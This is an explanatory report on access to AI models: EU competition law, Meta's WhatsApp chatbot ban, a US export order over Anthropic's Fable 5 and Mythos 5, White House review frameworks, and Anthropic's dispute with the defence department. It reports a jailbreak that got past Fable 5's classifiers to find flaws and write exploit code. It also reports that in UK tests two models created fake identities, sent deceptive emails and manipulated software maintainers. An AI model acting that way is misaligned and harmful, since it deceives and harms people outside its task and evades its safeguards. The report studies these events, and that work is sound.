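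Article 102 also covers abuse by several companies that are dominant together. In 2002 the EU's lower court set out the usual conditions: each company must be able to see what the others are doing, the group must be able to punish any member that deviates, and neither outside competitors nor customers can be strong enough to disrupt the group's coordination. Frontier developers publish their prices, which makes them easy to monitor, but their private contracts and frequent model releases make monitoring harder. Open-weight developers compete from outside the group. Anthropic's quick move to support Cursor after OpenAI's notice also suggests that the frontier developers are not collectively dominant.

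### The dispute over the doctrine

Zapata Sevilla accepts that access to general-purpose models could become essential, but he wants courts to order it only rarely. Companies pay for expensive models partly in the hope of selling their own products on top of them. Many of their investments fail, as Microsoft's Windows Phone and the social network Google Plus did. An order to share the successes would reduce the reward for investing while leaving the company with all the losses. He would find an abuse only if objective evidence, such as the company giving up short-term profits as in *Aspen*, left no explanation for the refusal except a wish to shut out competitors.

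Hovenkamp agrees that forced sharing can discourage investment, but only when it remedies a primary refusal rather than a secondary one. His example is a company that spends heavily on satellites and becomes the only seller of fast internet access in rural areas. In a primary refusal, the company won't let competitors use its satellites to sell internet access. In a secondary refusal, it blocks other companies' internet telephone services so that its subscribers have to use its own. An order against the secondary refusal would leave the satellite monopoly intact, so the company would still have its main reason to build the satellites.

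Hovenkamp also thinks the usual test, which asks whether a refusal excludes rivals, cannot work for primary refusals because it would condemn nearly all of them. Suppose the satellite company can sell Q subscriptions at a price of 100 − Q and has no running costs. Alone, it sells 50 at a price of 50 and earns 2,500. If it lets an equal competitor use the satellites, the usual model of two companies choosing how much to sell predicts that each will sell about 33 at a price of about 33 and earn about 1,110. Even if the competitor handed over its whole profit as a fee, the owner would earn only about 2,220. Refusing is more profitable, but only because it prevents competition. He argues that courts avoided condemning nearly all primary refusals by demanding nearly impossible proof, and then applied the same demands to secondary refusals. He would leave primary refusals to patent law and regulators,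 and make secondary refusals unlawful if they shut competitors out of an appreciable part of the second market.

Under this proposal, a developer that cut off a coding tool to help its own would face the easier test. OpenAI's notice to Cursor mixed the two kinds, because Cursor competed with Codex and its new owner, SpaceX, was training models that competed with OpenAI's. Cursor would probably have lost anyway, because OpenAI had no monopoly and handled little of Cursor's traffic.

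Nachbar (2023), in *Essential Facilities and the Law of the Hammer*, objects that a claimant can satisfy all four *MCI* elements of the essential facilities doctrine without showing that the refusal was anticompetitive. In 1992 the Supreme Court considered a claim that Kodak had refused to sell copier parts to independent repair companies, and Nachbar thinks the parts would have passed the *MCI* test. The case was persuasive because of a wider pattern of conduct intended to exclude those companies. If a claimant has to prove such conduct as well as market power, the doctrine adds nothing to ordinary monopoly law. Guggenberger would give competitors a right of access when they depend on a monopolist's facility and cannot reasonably duplicate it, whatever the owner's motive. Hovenkamp's test for secondary refusals meets much of Nachbar's concern, because it requires evidence of harm to competition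 in a second market.

Nachbar also doubts that courts can manage access. American regulators spent years defining how other services could connect to AT&T's network, although telephone technology changed slowly. Access to inference would be harder to manage because developers replace their models several times a year, so an order naming one model would soon be out of date. Guggenberger replies that critics exaggerate these difficulties and disregard the alternatives. A court could follow the St Louis order and make the parties negotiate under threat of something worse. It could also order a developer to give the claimant the same models, prices and limits as similar customers, but that would not help if the developer had stopped selling the model to anyone.

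Barnett (2026), in *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, thinks regulators are trying to punish offences before anyone commits them. Nokia and BlackBerry looked unbeatable in mobile phones until the iPhone arrived. AI developers also usually work with several large technology companies, which reduces the risk that any of them could shut out competitors. Barnett writes about investments and partnerships, not refusals to supply, but the recent history of inference supports him because the leading model changes often. Teresa Ribera, the European Commission's competition chief, takes the opposite view in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (Ribera, 2026). She says that regulators acted too slowly in earlier technology markets and may have let some companies become impossible to challenge. She was defending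 an order against Meta, whose hold on its users has lasted much longer than any model's lead.

### Meta's rule on chatbots in WhatsApp

Businesses use an API to message their customers on WhatsApp, which Meta owns. Until January 2026, AI companies could also use it to offer assistants such as ChatGPT and Perplexity inside the app. In October 2025, Meta announced terms that would ban every general-purpose assistant except its own, Meta AI, from 15 January 2026.

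The Italian competition authority, the AGCM (2025), was already investigating Meta's prominent placement of Meta AI in WhatsApp. In November it widened the investigation to the new terms, and in December it imposed interim measures, which are temporary orders that apply until an authority decides a case. The European Commission opened its own case in December and extended it to Italy in April 2026. This ended the AGCM's jurisdiction, according to *Italy drops Meta AI probe; EU takes over case* (MLex, 2026). The AGCM closed its case in June (Armellini, 2026, *Italy regulator drops investigation into Meta's WhatsApp AI bot*).

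In March 2026, Meta let other assistants return to WhatsApp for a fee that Ribera said was too high for competitors to sustain. On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days, on the terms that had applied before October. The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) says that the order lasts until a final decision, and Ribera gave June 2029 as the latest date. Meta risks a fine of up to 10% of its annual turnover if it disobeys.

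Meta complained that the order lets OpenAI and other very large companies use a paid service for free while European businesses pay for it, according to Chan (2026) in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*. Ribera replied that Meta only had to return to what it had previously chosen to do. The full decision, published in October, also rejects Meta's arguments that assistants did not need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified excluding them, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

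Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August, according to its lawyers, Slaughter and May. The Commission has imposed interim measures only once before under the current rules, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019. Steptoe's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants* notes that the Commission also imposed them on IMS Health in 2001, under older rules. The court suspended those measures within months because the legal reasoning was open to serious doubt and the harm was not irreparable.

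The main investigation continues and has no deadline. The law firm Steptoe expects the outcome to depend on whether access to WhatsApp is indispensable for other assistants. The Commission may not have to prove indispensability. It described WhatsApp's API as infrastructure "developed for and previously open to third parties", which is close to the reasoning in the Android Auto case.

The WhatsApp case concerns access to users, not to inference. The excluded companies already had models to run, and Meta controlled a way to reach potential users. WhatsApp had more than 37 million users in Italy in 2025, according to the AGCM, and, as with Facebook, it is hard for one person to leave while their contacts stay. A company can stop using a model's API without others doing the same, so a model provider's dominance would be harder to prove.

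The case is still useful to customers who lose access to a model. Steptoe notes that an authority can condemn the withdrawal of existing access more easily than a first refusal. Interim measures are faster than a full case, but the Commission's order still came almost eight months after Meta announced the ban. An open-weight model could catch up with many of a closed model's capabilities in that time.

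### The Digital Markets Act

The Digital Markets Act, which the EU adopted in 2022, avoids some of these delays by setting duties in advance. It applies to gatekeepers, which are companies the Commission has designated because businesses depend on them to reach customers. The duties cover only the services named in each designation. Meta is a gatekeeper, but the Commission relied on Article 102 against it because none of the act's duties fitted the case. Steptoe points to the duty to open messaging services, which helps competing messaging services but not AI assistants.

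The act doesn't directly cover the sale of access to a model. The Commission can designate gatekeepers only for listed services, which include search engines, operating systems, virtual assistants and cloud computing. General-purpose models are not on the list, as Zapata Sevilla points out. The act can still affect AI products that depend on a listed service. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must give competing AI services access to the Android features that its own Gemini uses. Like the WhatsApp order, these proceedings concern how AI services reach users.

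Cloud computing is closer to inference because cloud companies host other developers' models. In November 2025 the Commission opened investigations into whether to designate Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, although neither met the act's usual size thresholds. It aimed to finish in about a year. Designation could make it easier for customers to move their data and software elsewhere, but it would not by itself oblige Amazon or Microsoft to host a particular model or serve a particular customer. The act's duty to offer access on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms covers only app stores, search engines and social networks.

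Under a similar national rule, Germany's competition authority can act against companies of "paramount significance" across several markets without first proving that they are dominant. But the rule has a fixed list of banned practices, and Zapata Sevilla doubts that the list would cover a refusal to supply a model.

Some scholars want to extend the Digital Markets Act to general-purpose models. An access duty of this kind would also change how European competition law applies. In a 2021 case about the telephone company Slovak Telekom, the Court of Justice held that the strict *Bronner* test does not apply to a company that the law already obliges to give access. Zapata Sevilla wants to keep the strict test, so he counts this as a reason not to create new access duties. In the United States, by contrast, the Supreme Court in *Trinko* treated an existing duty to share as a reason not to apply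 antitrust law.

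## Government orders that cut off or limit access

A government can cut off access to a model in an evening, while courts can take years to decide whether a company must supply a customer. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two models that Anthropic had released three days earlier, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. The restrictions lasted 18 days. That summer, American officials also delayed the general release of an OpenAI model and drew up a procedure for reviewing later models, but did not publish it.

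### The order of 12 June

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that look like hacking. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that find and fix security flaws. About 200 firms had access to Mythos in early June, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

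Soon after the release, the government learned that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers' prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Amazon both invests in Anthropic and competes with it. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House before the order. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, would neither confirm nor deny this to a House committee, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the department had acted on its own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. Whatever Amazon's motive, a company in its position could use a government's fears to damage a competitor.

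The order was a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access, anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*. Anthropic received it early that evening and had disabled both models by midnight. Its older models stayed on sale.

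Lutnick lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June he exempted Mythos 5 for the organisations listed in an annex to a second letter. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own, according to Tech Policy Press. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that the list had more than 100 organisations, all American companies or federal agencies. The letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. On 30 June Lutnick wrote that neither model needed a licence any longer (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026), and Anthropic put Fable 5 back on sale worldwide the next day.

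### When a prompt counts as an export

American export controls also apply within the United States. If someone there releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national, the law treats this "deemed export" as an export to that person's country. An engineer in Texas who shows a controlled chip design to an Indian colleague on a work visa is treated as having exported it to India. US citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign nationals under this rule.

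Lutnick used an "is informed" letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that BIS can send one to tell a single company, confidentially, that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but Kessler told the House committee that "is informed" letters don't need those departments' formal approval, and that no interagency review had taken place before this one.

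The letter relied on two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. But the order covered every country, so it barred a Canadian lawyer as well as a Chinese intelligence officer. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence worldwide.

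Whether the order was lawful depends largely on whether answering a prompt releases any technology. Someone who uses Fable 5 through the API gets an answer but never sees the model's weights, design or source code. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software remotely was not an export if they received no technology or source code. Mayer Brown points out that Congress has been considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators think BIS lacks that power.

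The government could reply that foreign developers can copy a model by distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's essay compares this with ordinary software. The regulations don't treat giving a foreigner a finished program as a deemed export, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct its source code. The comparison weakens the government's case but doesn't settle it, because automated questioning may take much less effort than reconstructing source code.

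Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested that an individual answer could count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop a controlled item. This theory better fits officials' concern about what the model could produce. But Lutnick's letter put the licence requirement on the models themselves and did not identify any controlled items that their answers would help someone develop.

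On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer that had used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. The department withdrew the controls a week later, which probably left the court with little to decide. BIS could therefore send a similar letter to another company before any court has ruled on whether such orders exceed the department's powers.

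### Why everyone lost access

CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the directive did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic shut the models down because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

When a law firm's contract-review application sends a request, Anthropic's servers can identify the firm's account but not whether the user is an American partner or a French trainee. The user's internet address would give a rough location, but the order also covered foreigners inside the United States. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* adds that companies build models into internal tools and autonomous agents, so a foreign employee may use a model without logging in to it. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign staff.

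The annex of 26 June solved the problem by listing organisations and exempting their foreign employees. Anthropic then had to check only which account a request came from. If sellers start verifying the nationality of individual users, a future order could cut off foreigners while Americans kept their service. This would limit the damage at home, but it would also give the government less reason to avoid issuing such an order.

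### The dispute over the jailbreak

The government said it feared that hostile foreigners would get past Fable 5's safeguards and use its hacking abilities. Kessler told Congress that the government assesses frontier models itself, and he cited the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Anthropic objected that the evidence didn't support such a drastic step. In its statement of 12 June, it said that the government had described the jailbreak only verbally, and that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. When the company later repeated the task with other models, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. If those results are right, the order kept foreigners from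 a capability they could still get from a Chinese company.

Anthropic had an interest in these results, but other researchers could easily check them because the models were on sale. The results don't fully address the concern, because a jailbreak that exposes only routine abilities may be followed by one that exposes the most dangerous ones. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. It also thinks someone will probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour.

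The disagreement was partly about how much evidence a government needs before it acts. Anthropic argued that if every developer had to recall a model over one narrow jailbreak, nearly all new releases would stop, since no developer can prevent all jailbreaks. The company supports letting the government block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set by statute.

Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether unrestricted models had the same capability, whether the department had tested all the models against the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted. A developer would need the answers to avoid a similar order.

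Anthropic changed its safeguards anyway. It trained a classifier that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases, but the classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. It also made four commitments to the government:

- early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff working alongside the official testers;
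- quick warnings about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
- dedicated teams and a significant amount of computing power for joint research;
- work towards a shared, voluntary security standard for all frontier developers.

Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first measure. Governments could use such a scale to decide when to intervene, although the companies writing it have models to sell.

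### Executive Order 14409

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, President Trump signed an order that seemed to favour a gentler approach. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs officials to build a classified process for testing how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and similar tasks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models pass a threshold and become "covered frontier models".

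A developer can volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. Early access lets the partners strengthen their own systems. A separate section asks agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get suitable tools, including covered models.

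If a developer finished a covered model on 1 September and gave it to the government that day, its trusted partners could receive the model on 1 October, but the order sets no date for a public release. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order also does not define a trusted partner, and that officials and a developer could in theory keep a model within a small group indefinitely. Fable 5 and its successor were released publicly, so this has not happened to every powerful model.

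An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days for review. Open-weight models are four to seven months behind on most measured tasks, so even a 30-day review, if it delays a launch, uses up between a seventh and a quarter of the developer's lead over them. The loss is smaller if the developer can do its own final testing during the review.

The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This limits only what officials can do under that section, and another part of the order preserves the powers that departments already have by law. The Commerce Department could therefore still issue Lutnick's letter under its export powers.

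The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a voluntary system can miss dangerous models if their developers decline to take part or the criteria are too narrow. It adds that storing sensitive details about many models in federal systems could attract attackers, and that the order relies on existing budgets.

### The restricted release of GPT-5.6

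OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6, the model family that includes GPT-5.6 Sol. On 26 June, the same day Lutnick partly relented on Mythos 5, OpenAI released the models only to a small group of partners and gave the government the partners' names. OpenAI said officials had requested this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news" on social media, and the company described the limit as a short-term step towards a wider release within weeks.

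The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The restriction had lasted 12 days. OpenAI said the government had requested the restriction, not ordered it, but the request came two weeks after the government had forced a competitor to withdraw its newest models.

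Later in July CNBC reported that officials were taking over the choice of who received new models. Under a programme called Gold Eagle, Anthropic and OpenAI would need the government's approval before giving partners early access, whereas each company had previously chosen its own partners (Quartz, 2026). According to Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, the White House said participation was voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. CNBC relied on two unnamed sources, and accounts differ on whether officials had already taken this power or were still moving to take it. The list attached to Lutnick's letter of 26 June is firmer evidence that the government was choosing recipients, because the list determined which organisations could use Mythos 5.

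### The unpublished framework

On 4 August, officials at the White House presented OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies with the voluntary framework required by the June order. According to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), the officials had no plans to publish it. Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people briefed on it.

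The framework reportedly covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks. Neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk" had a clear definition, according to a source cited in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). Developers can submit a nearly finished model for up to 30 days of joint review by officials from several agencies, who keep it in a high-security environment. The developer's own employees may also have limited access to the model during the review, which would matter to a company that uses its unreleased models to write code or do research.

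Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the framework leaves out open-weight models. This is a strange gap in a plan to review models before release, because the government can still act against a closed model after its release, as it did with Fable 5, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The exemption means less delay for open-weight developers, but some of them worry that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

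Companies that haven't seen the White House framework for testing AI models can't easily prepare for it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that groups on the left and the right were asking the White House to publish it. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a separate set of voluntary promises, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which focuses on independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). It did not replace the framework or make it public. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and who had access to it.

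Any reviews that took place did not keep newer models from ordinary customers. By early December, Anthropic was selling a successor to Fable 5, and programmers could use OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the coding tool that SpaceX had bought.

### Licensing in practice

A licensing system has a rule against acting without permission, an official who can grant it, and a penalty for going ahead anyway. Anthropic faced all three in June, although the licence formally concerned exports. The dispute is over whether frontier developers now need the government's permission in practice to release a model domestically.

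Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration now decides what standards a model must meet, who can have it early and when the public can have it, all without a law from Congress. He sees the action against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer, and says OpenAI's decision to limit GPT-5.6 suggests that the threat worked. He also worries that officials could show favouritism, for example by secretly letting one political party's national committee use a new model before an election, or by approving a company in which the president's family had invested while delaying its competitor. He doesn't accuse officials of having done either.

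In June, the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports technological progress, reached a similar conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026). Its main complaint was that nobody, including the administration, seemed to know what a company had to do to get approval. Saif Khan, a technology adviser under President Biden, called the approvals "almost vibes-based", according to PYMNTS. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, also sees a licensing system forming. The critics include people who want more regulation of AI and people who want less.

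Just Security's article adds a reason why large developers might accept such a system. A company on good terms with officials can help choose the trusted partners and shape rules that its smaller competitors must follow. The article borrows Farrell and Newman's chokepoint effect, but describes the government also using this power to favor some domestic companies over others.

The administration's defenders can point to the clause disclaiming any licensing, the voluntary wording and the short duration of both restrictions. They can also argue that the danger is real. In July Britain's AI Security Institute found that Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during cybersecurity tests, as Nolan reported. The models created fake identities, sent deceptive emails and tried to manipulate the people who maintain software projects. The institute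 had given them internet access and turned off important safeguards, so these tests don't show how often customers would see such behaviour. The results are a good reason to test models before release, but not to ban users based on nationality.

The claim that the system is voluntary is harder to defend. When a congressman asked what would happen if the next developer did not come forward, Kessler replied that developers were now aware of the "tools at our disposal" for restricting a model's distribution. A developer can refuse a review, but it risks an export order. Conner's description is therefore mostly right for the largest closed developers, at least when officials think a model is dangerous. The system lacks other features of ordinary licensing, such as published criteria, decision deadlines and a right of appeal. A case in which a developer kept refusing would be better evidence of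 how coercive the system is, but the companies in the known cases eventually cooperated.

Conner would let the government stop a dangerous model, and he accepts that the action over Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to authorise temporary restrictions and let courts review them.

### Who lost what

Most Fable 5 customers could return to Opus 4.8. The security organisations that used Mythos 5 lost more, because no other model on sale matched its ability to find flaws.

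| Users | What they lost | For how long | Nearest substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 customers worldwide | The new model | 12 June to 1 July | Opus 4.8 or another developer's model |
| American organisations on the annex list | Mythos 5 | About two weeks | Weaker models such as Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 |
| Other Mythos 5 users, including foreign ones | Mythos 5 | At least until 30 June | Weaker models |
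| Customers waiting for GPT-5.6 | An open launch | 26 June to about 8 July | GPT-5.5 |

Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check whether their software was set to adopt the newest Claude model automatically, because it might have stopped working. A company that switched to Opus 4.8 might also have had to confirm that its customers, regulators and internal policies allowed the change. These burdens were mostly small.

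Judged by the five conditions drawn from earlier chokepoints, the order gave the government little leverage over Fable 5's users. Concentration was low because other developers sold models nearly as good. Users didn't yet depend on the model and could replace it quickly. Anthropic couldn't cut off only foreigners, so Americans lost the service too.

The order also hurt the United States. Though meant to protect national security, it took the strongest tool for finding software flaws away from American defenders for two weeks. It came weeks after Anthropic had filed confidentially to go public, and Bove noted that the government's power to turn off the company's models could worry investors. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors sell their models abroad. Anthropic's lost sales are hard to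 estimate, partly because customers who returned to Opus 4.8 were still paying Anthropic.

The government had much more leverage over Anthropic itself. One department could stop all sales of Anthropic's newest model, and a company with its staff and most of its business in the United States can't quickly move to another jurisdiction. The letter targeted Anthropic alone and took the department almost no effort to send. In the formula L = d × T + M + W, T is the time needed to find a substitute. That time is years for a developer trying to escape its own government, but only days for many of the developer's customers. This helps explain why Anthropic gave the government early access to future models, staff and computing power, even though it thought the order was a mistake.

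The R Street Institute argues that export controls work only where officials can monitor physical goods, for example by tracking serial numbers. The June order suggests this is only partly true of inference. Anthropic stopped the whole service in less than seven hours, but the order could not cut off foreigners without also cutting off Americans. Controls on inference are therefore easy to enforce when a government is willing to cut off everyone or can list the customers who may keep access.

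In June the US government restricted only two Anthropic models and then the launch of GPT-5.6, so foreigners kept access to GPT-5.5 and other strong American models. An order covering every leading American developer would be far more powerful, because foreign customers would have to use open-weight models that were months behind or whatever their own countries could build.

### How other governments responded

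Allied governments mostly asked for access. On 1 July, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission hoped to intensify its talks with Anthropic about access to Mythos, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). In the meantime, the EU was using GPT-5.5-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work. An EU delegation was in the United States to plan talks on frontier models, chips and cybersecurity. Regnier added that the EU would not negotiate over its own legislation, so it had not visibly conceded anything on its AI rules to gain access.

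A week earlier the EU and several European governments had joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of chips and critical minerals. The United States wanted their help with the supply chain while restricting their access to the models that depend on it. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that strategic partners should help set the controls so that they all apply similar standards. The Emirates had a particular interest in this because OpenAI was involved in building a large data centre there.

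*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the order as part of a wider shift in which national security officials decide who can use the best models, with little open political debate. That is uncomfortable for Britain because its AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. In October, Conner asked whether the new framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, Britain could lose the chance to test American models before they go on sale.

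The licence requirement has ended, but the Commerce Department can restrict other countries' access again. A.J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs at the Canadian AI company Cohere, told Axios that governments would work with the American system where they could and "build around what we can't". Cohere sells an alternative to the American models, so it benefits if governments believe they need one. Building around the American models would take most countries years, and in July the European Commission was still asking Anthropic for access.

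## The supplier's power over governments and the public

A company that sells inference might use access as political power by refusing to let a government use its models for certain purposes, favouring some political actors over others, or keeping its strongest models for itself. Anthropic refused some uses in its dispute with the US defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The dispute began months before the export order of June 2026, and the department has since moved nearly all its classified AI work to other suppliers.

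### The two uses Anthropic refused

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 they had special versions called Claude Gov, and in July the Department of Defense awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for military customers were already looser than its commercial terms. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

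In autumn 2025 the department wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a new platform for its staff. It told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses" of the model. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two.

Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons on grounds of reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude could not yet do this work dependably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI makes possible practices that existing law was not written to address. A model might be able to combine the purchases, movements and posts of millions of people, which no human analyst could do. If no law forbids this, a promise to use the model lawfully does not prevent it.

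The department replied that elected leaders and the officials they appoint decide what the military does within the law. Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations. Under Secretary Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, said Anthropic's leaders had told him officials would have to call the company in real time for permission to cross either line. Amodei said the company had never objected to particular operations, and he repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

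### What each side could threaten

Anthropic had less control over the military than over an ordinary API customer. Once it supplied the model to the department or a main contractor, it couldn't see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Its two restrictions on use existed only in the contract. Anthropic could complain of a breach or withhold newer versions, but it couldn't stop a forbidden use in progress.

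Hegseth could threaten much more. On 24 February 2026 he gave Amodei until 5 pm on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that excludes a company from sensitive defence contracts, and bar it from working with any federal agency. He warned that he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. The threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

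Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving heavy users such as the department six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and added that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Under that rule, a company making aircraft parts for the air force could not have used Claude to write its advertising.

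More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic, worried about how the measures would affect them. The company estimated that, if the measures took full effect, it would lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

The department's losses were far smaller. In the formula L = d × T + M + W, its daily loss *d* was close to zero, because its copies of Claude kept running while it looked for replacements. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that Michael estimated on 10 September that about 90% of the classified work had moved. Work on Maven, a military intelligence system built by the software company Palantir, had moved months earlier. Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster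 than both. He was a party to the dispute, but if he was even roughly right, the lasting loss *W* was small too.

One official told Vincent that Claude at home did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official attributed the difference to GenAI.mil's lack of agents and API access, which a different model would not fix.

The department could switch because other suppliers accepted its terms. OpenAI announced a deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. A few days later its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that they don't "get to weigh in" on whether particular military strikes were good or bad, according to a CNBC transcript quoted in Techdirt's *Anthropic stories*. Anthropic's refusal kept Claude out of the two uses but did little to stop the department from pursuing them with another model. If all the leading developers had refused, the department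 would have had to use open-weight models, train its own, or compel one of the developers to cooperate.

Anthropic had some leverage because officials wanted its model. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal letter designating it a risk, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. In April Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the forerunner of Mythos 5. White House officials met Amodei about it on 17 April, and news reports said that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the defence department, had begun to deploy it. In August Anthropic still sold to more American businesses than OpenAI did. The government held the stronger position, but it could not make Anthropic drop the two restrictions.

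### The court rulings

Hegseth had used two different laws to designate Anthropic a risk, so the company sued in two courts and got opposite answers.

In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond first. She also found that the designation went beyond the powers granted by a law meant for adversaries who might sabotage military systems. The department had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, while the same two restrictions were in force, and nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the argument became public.

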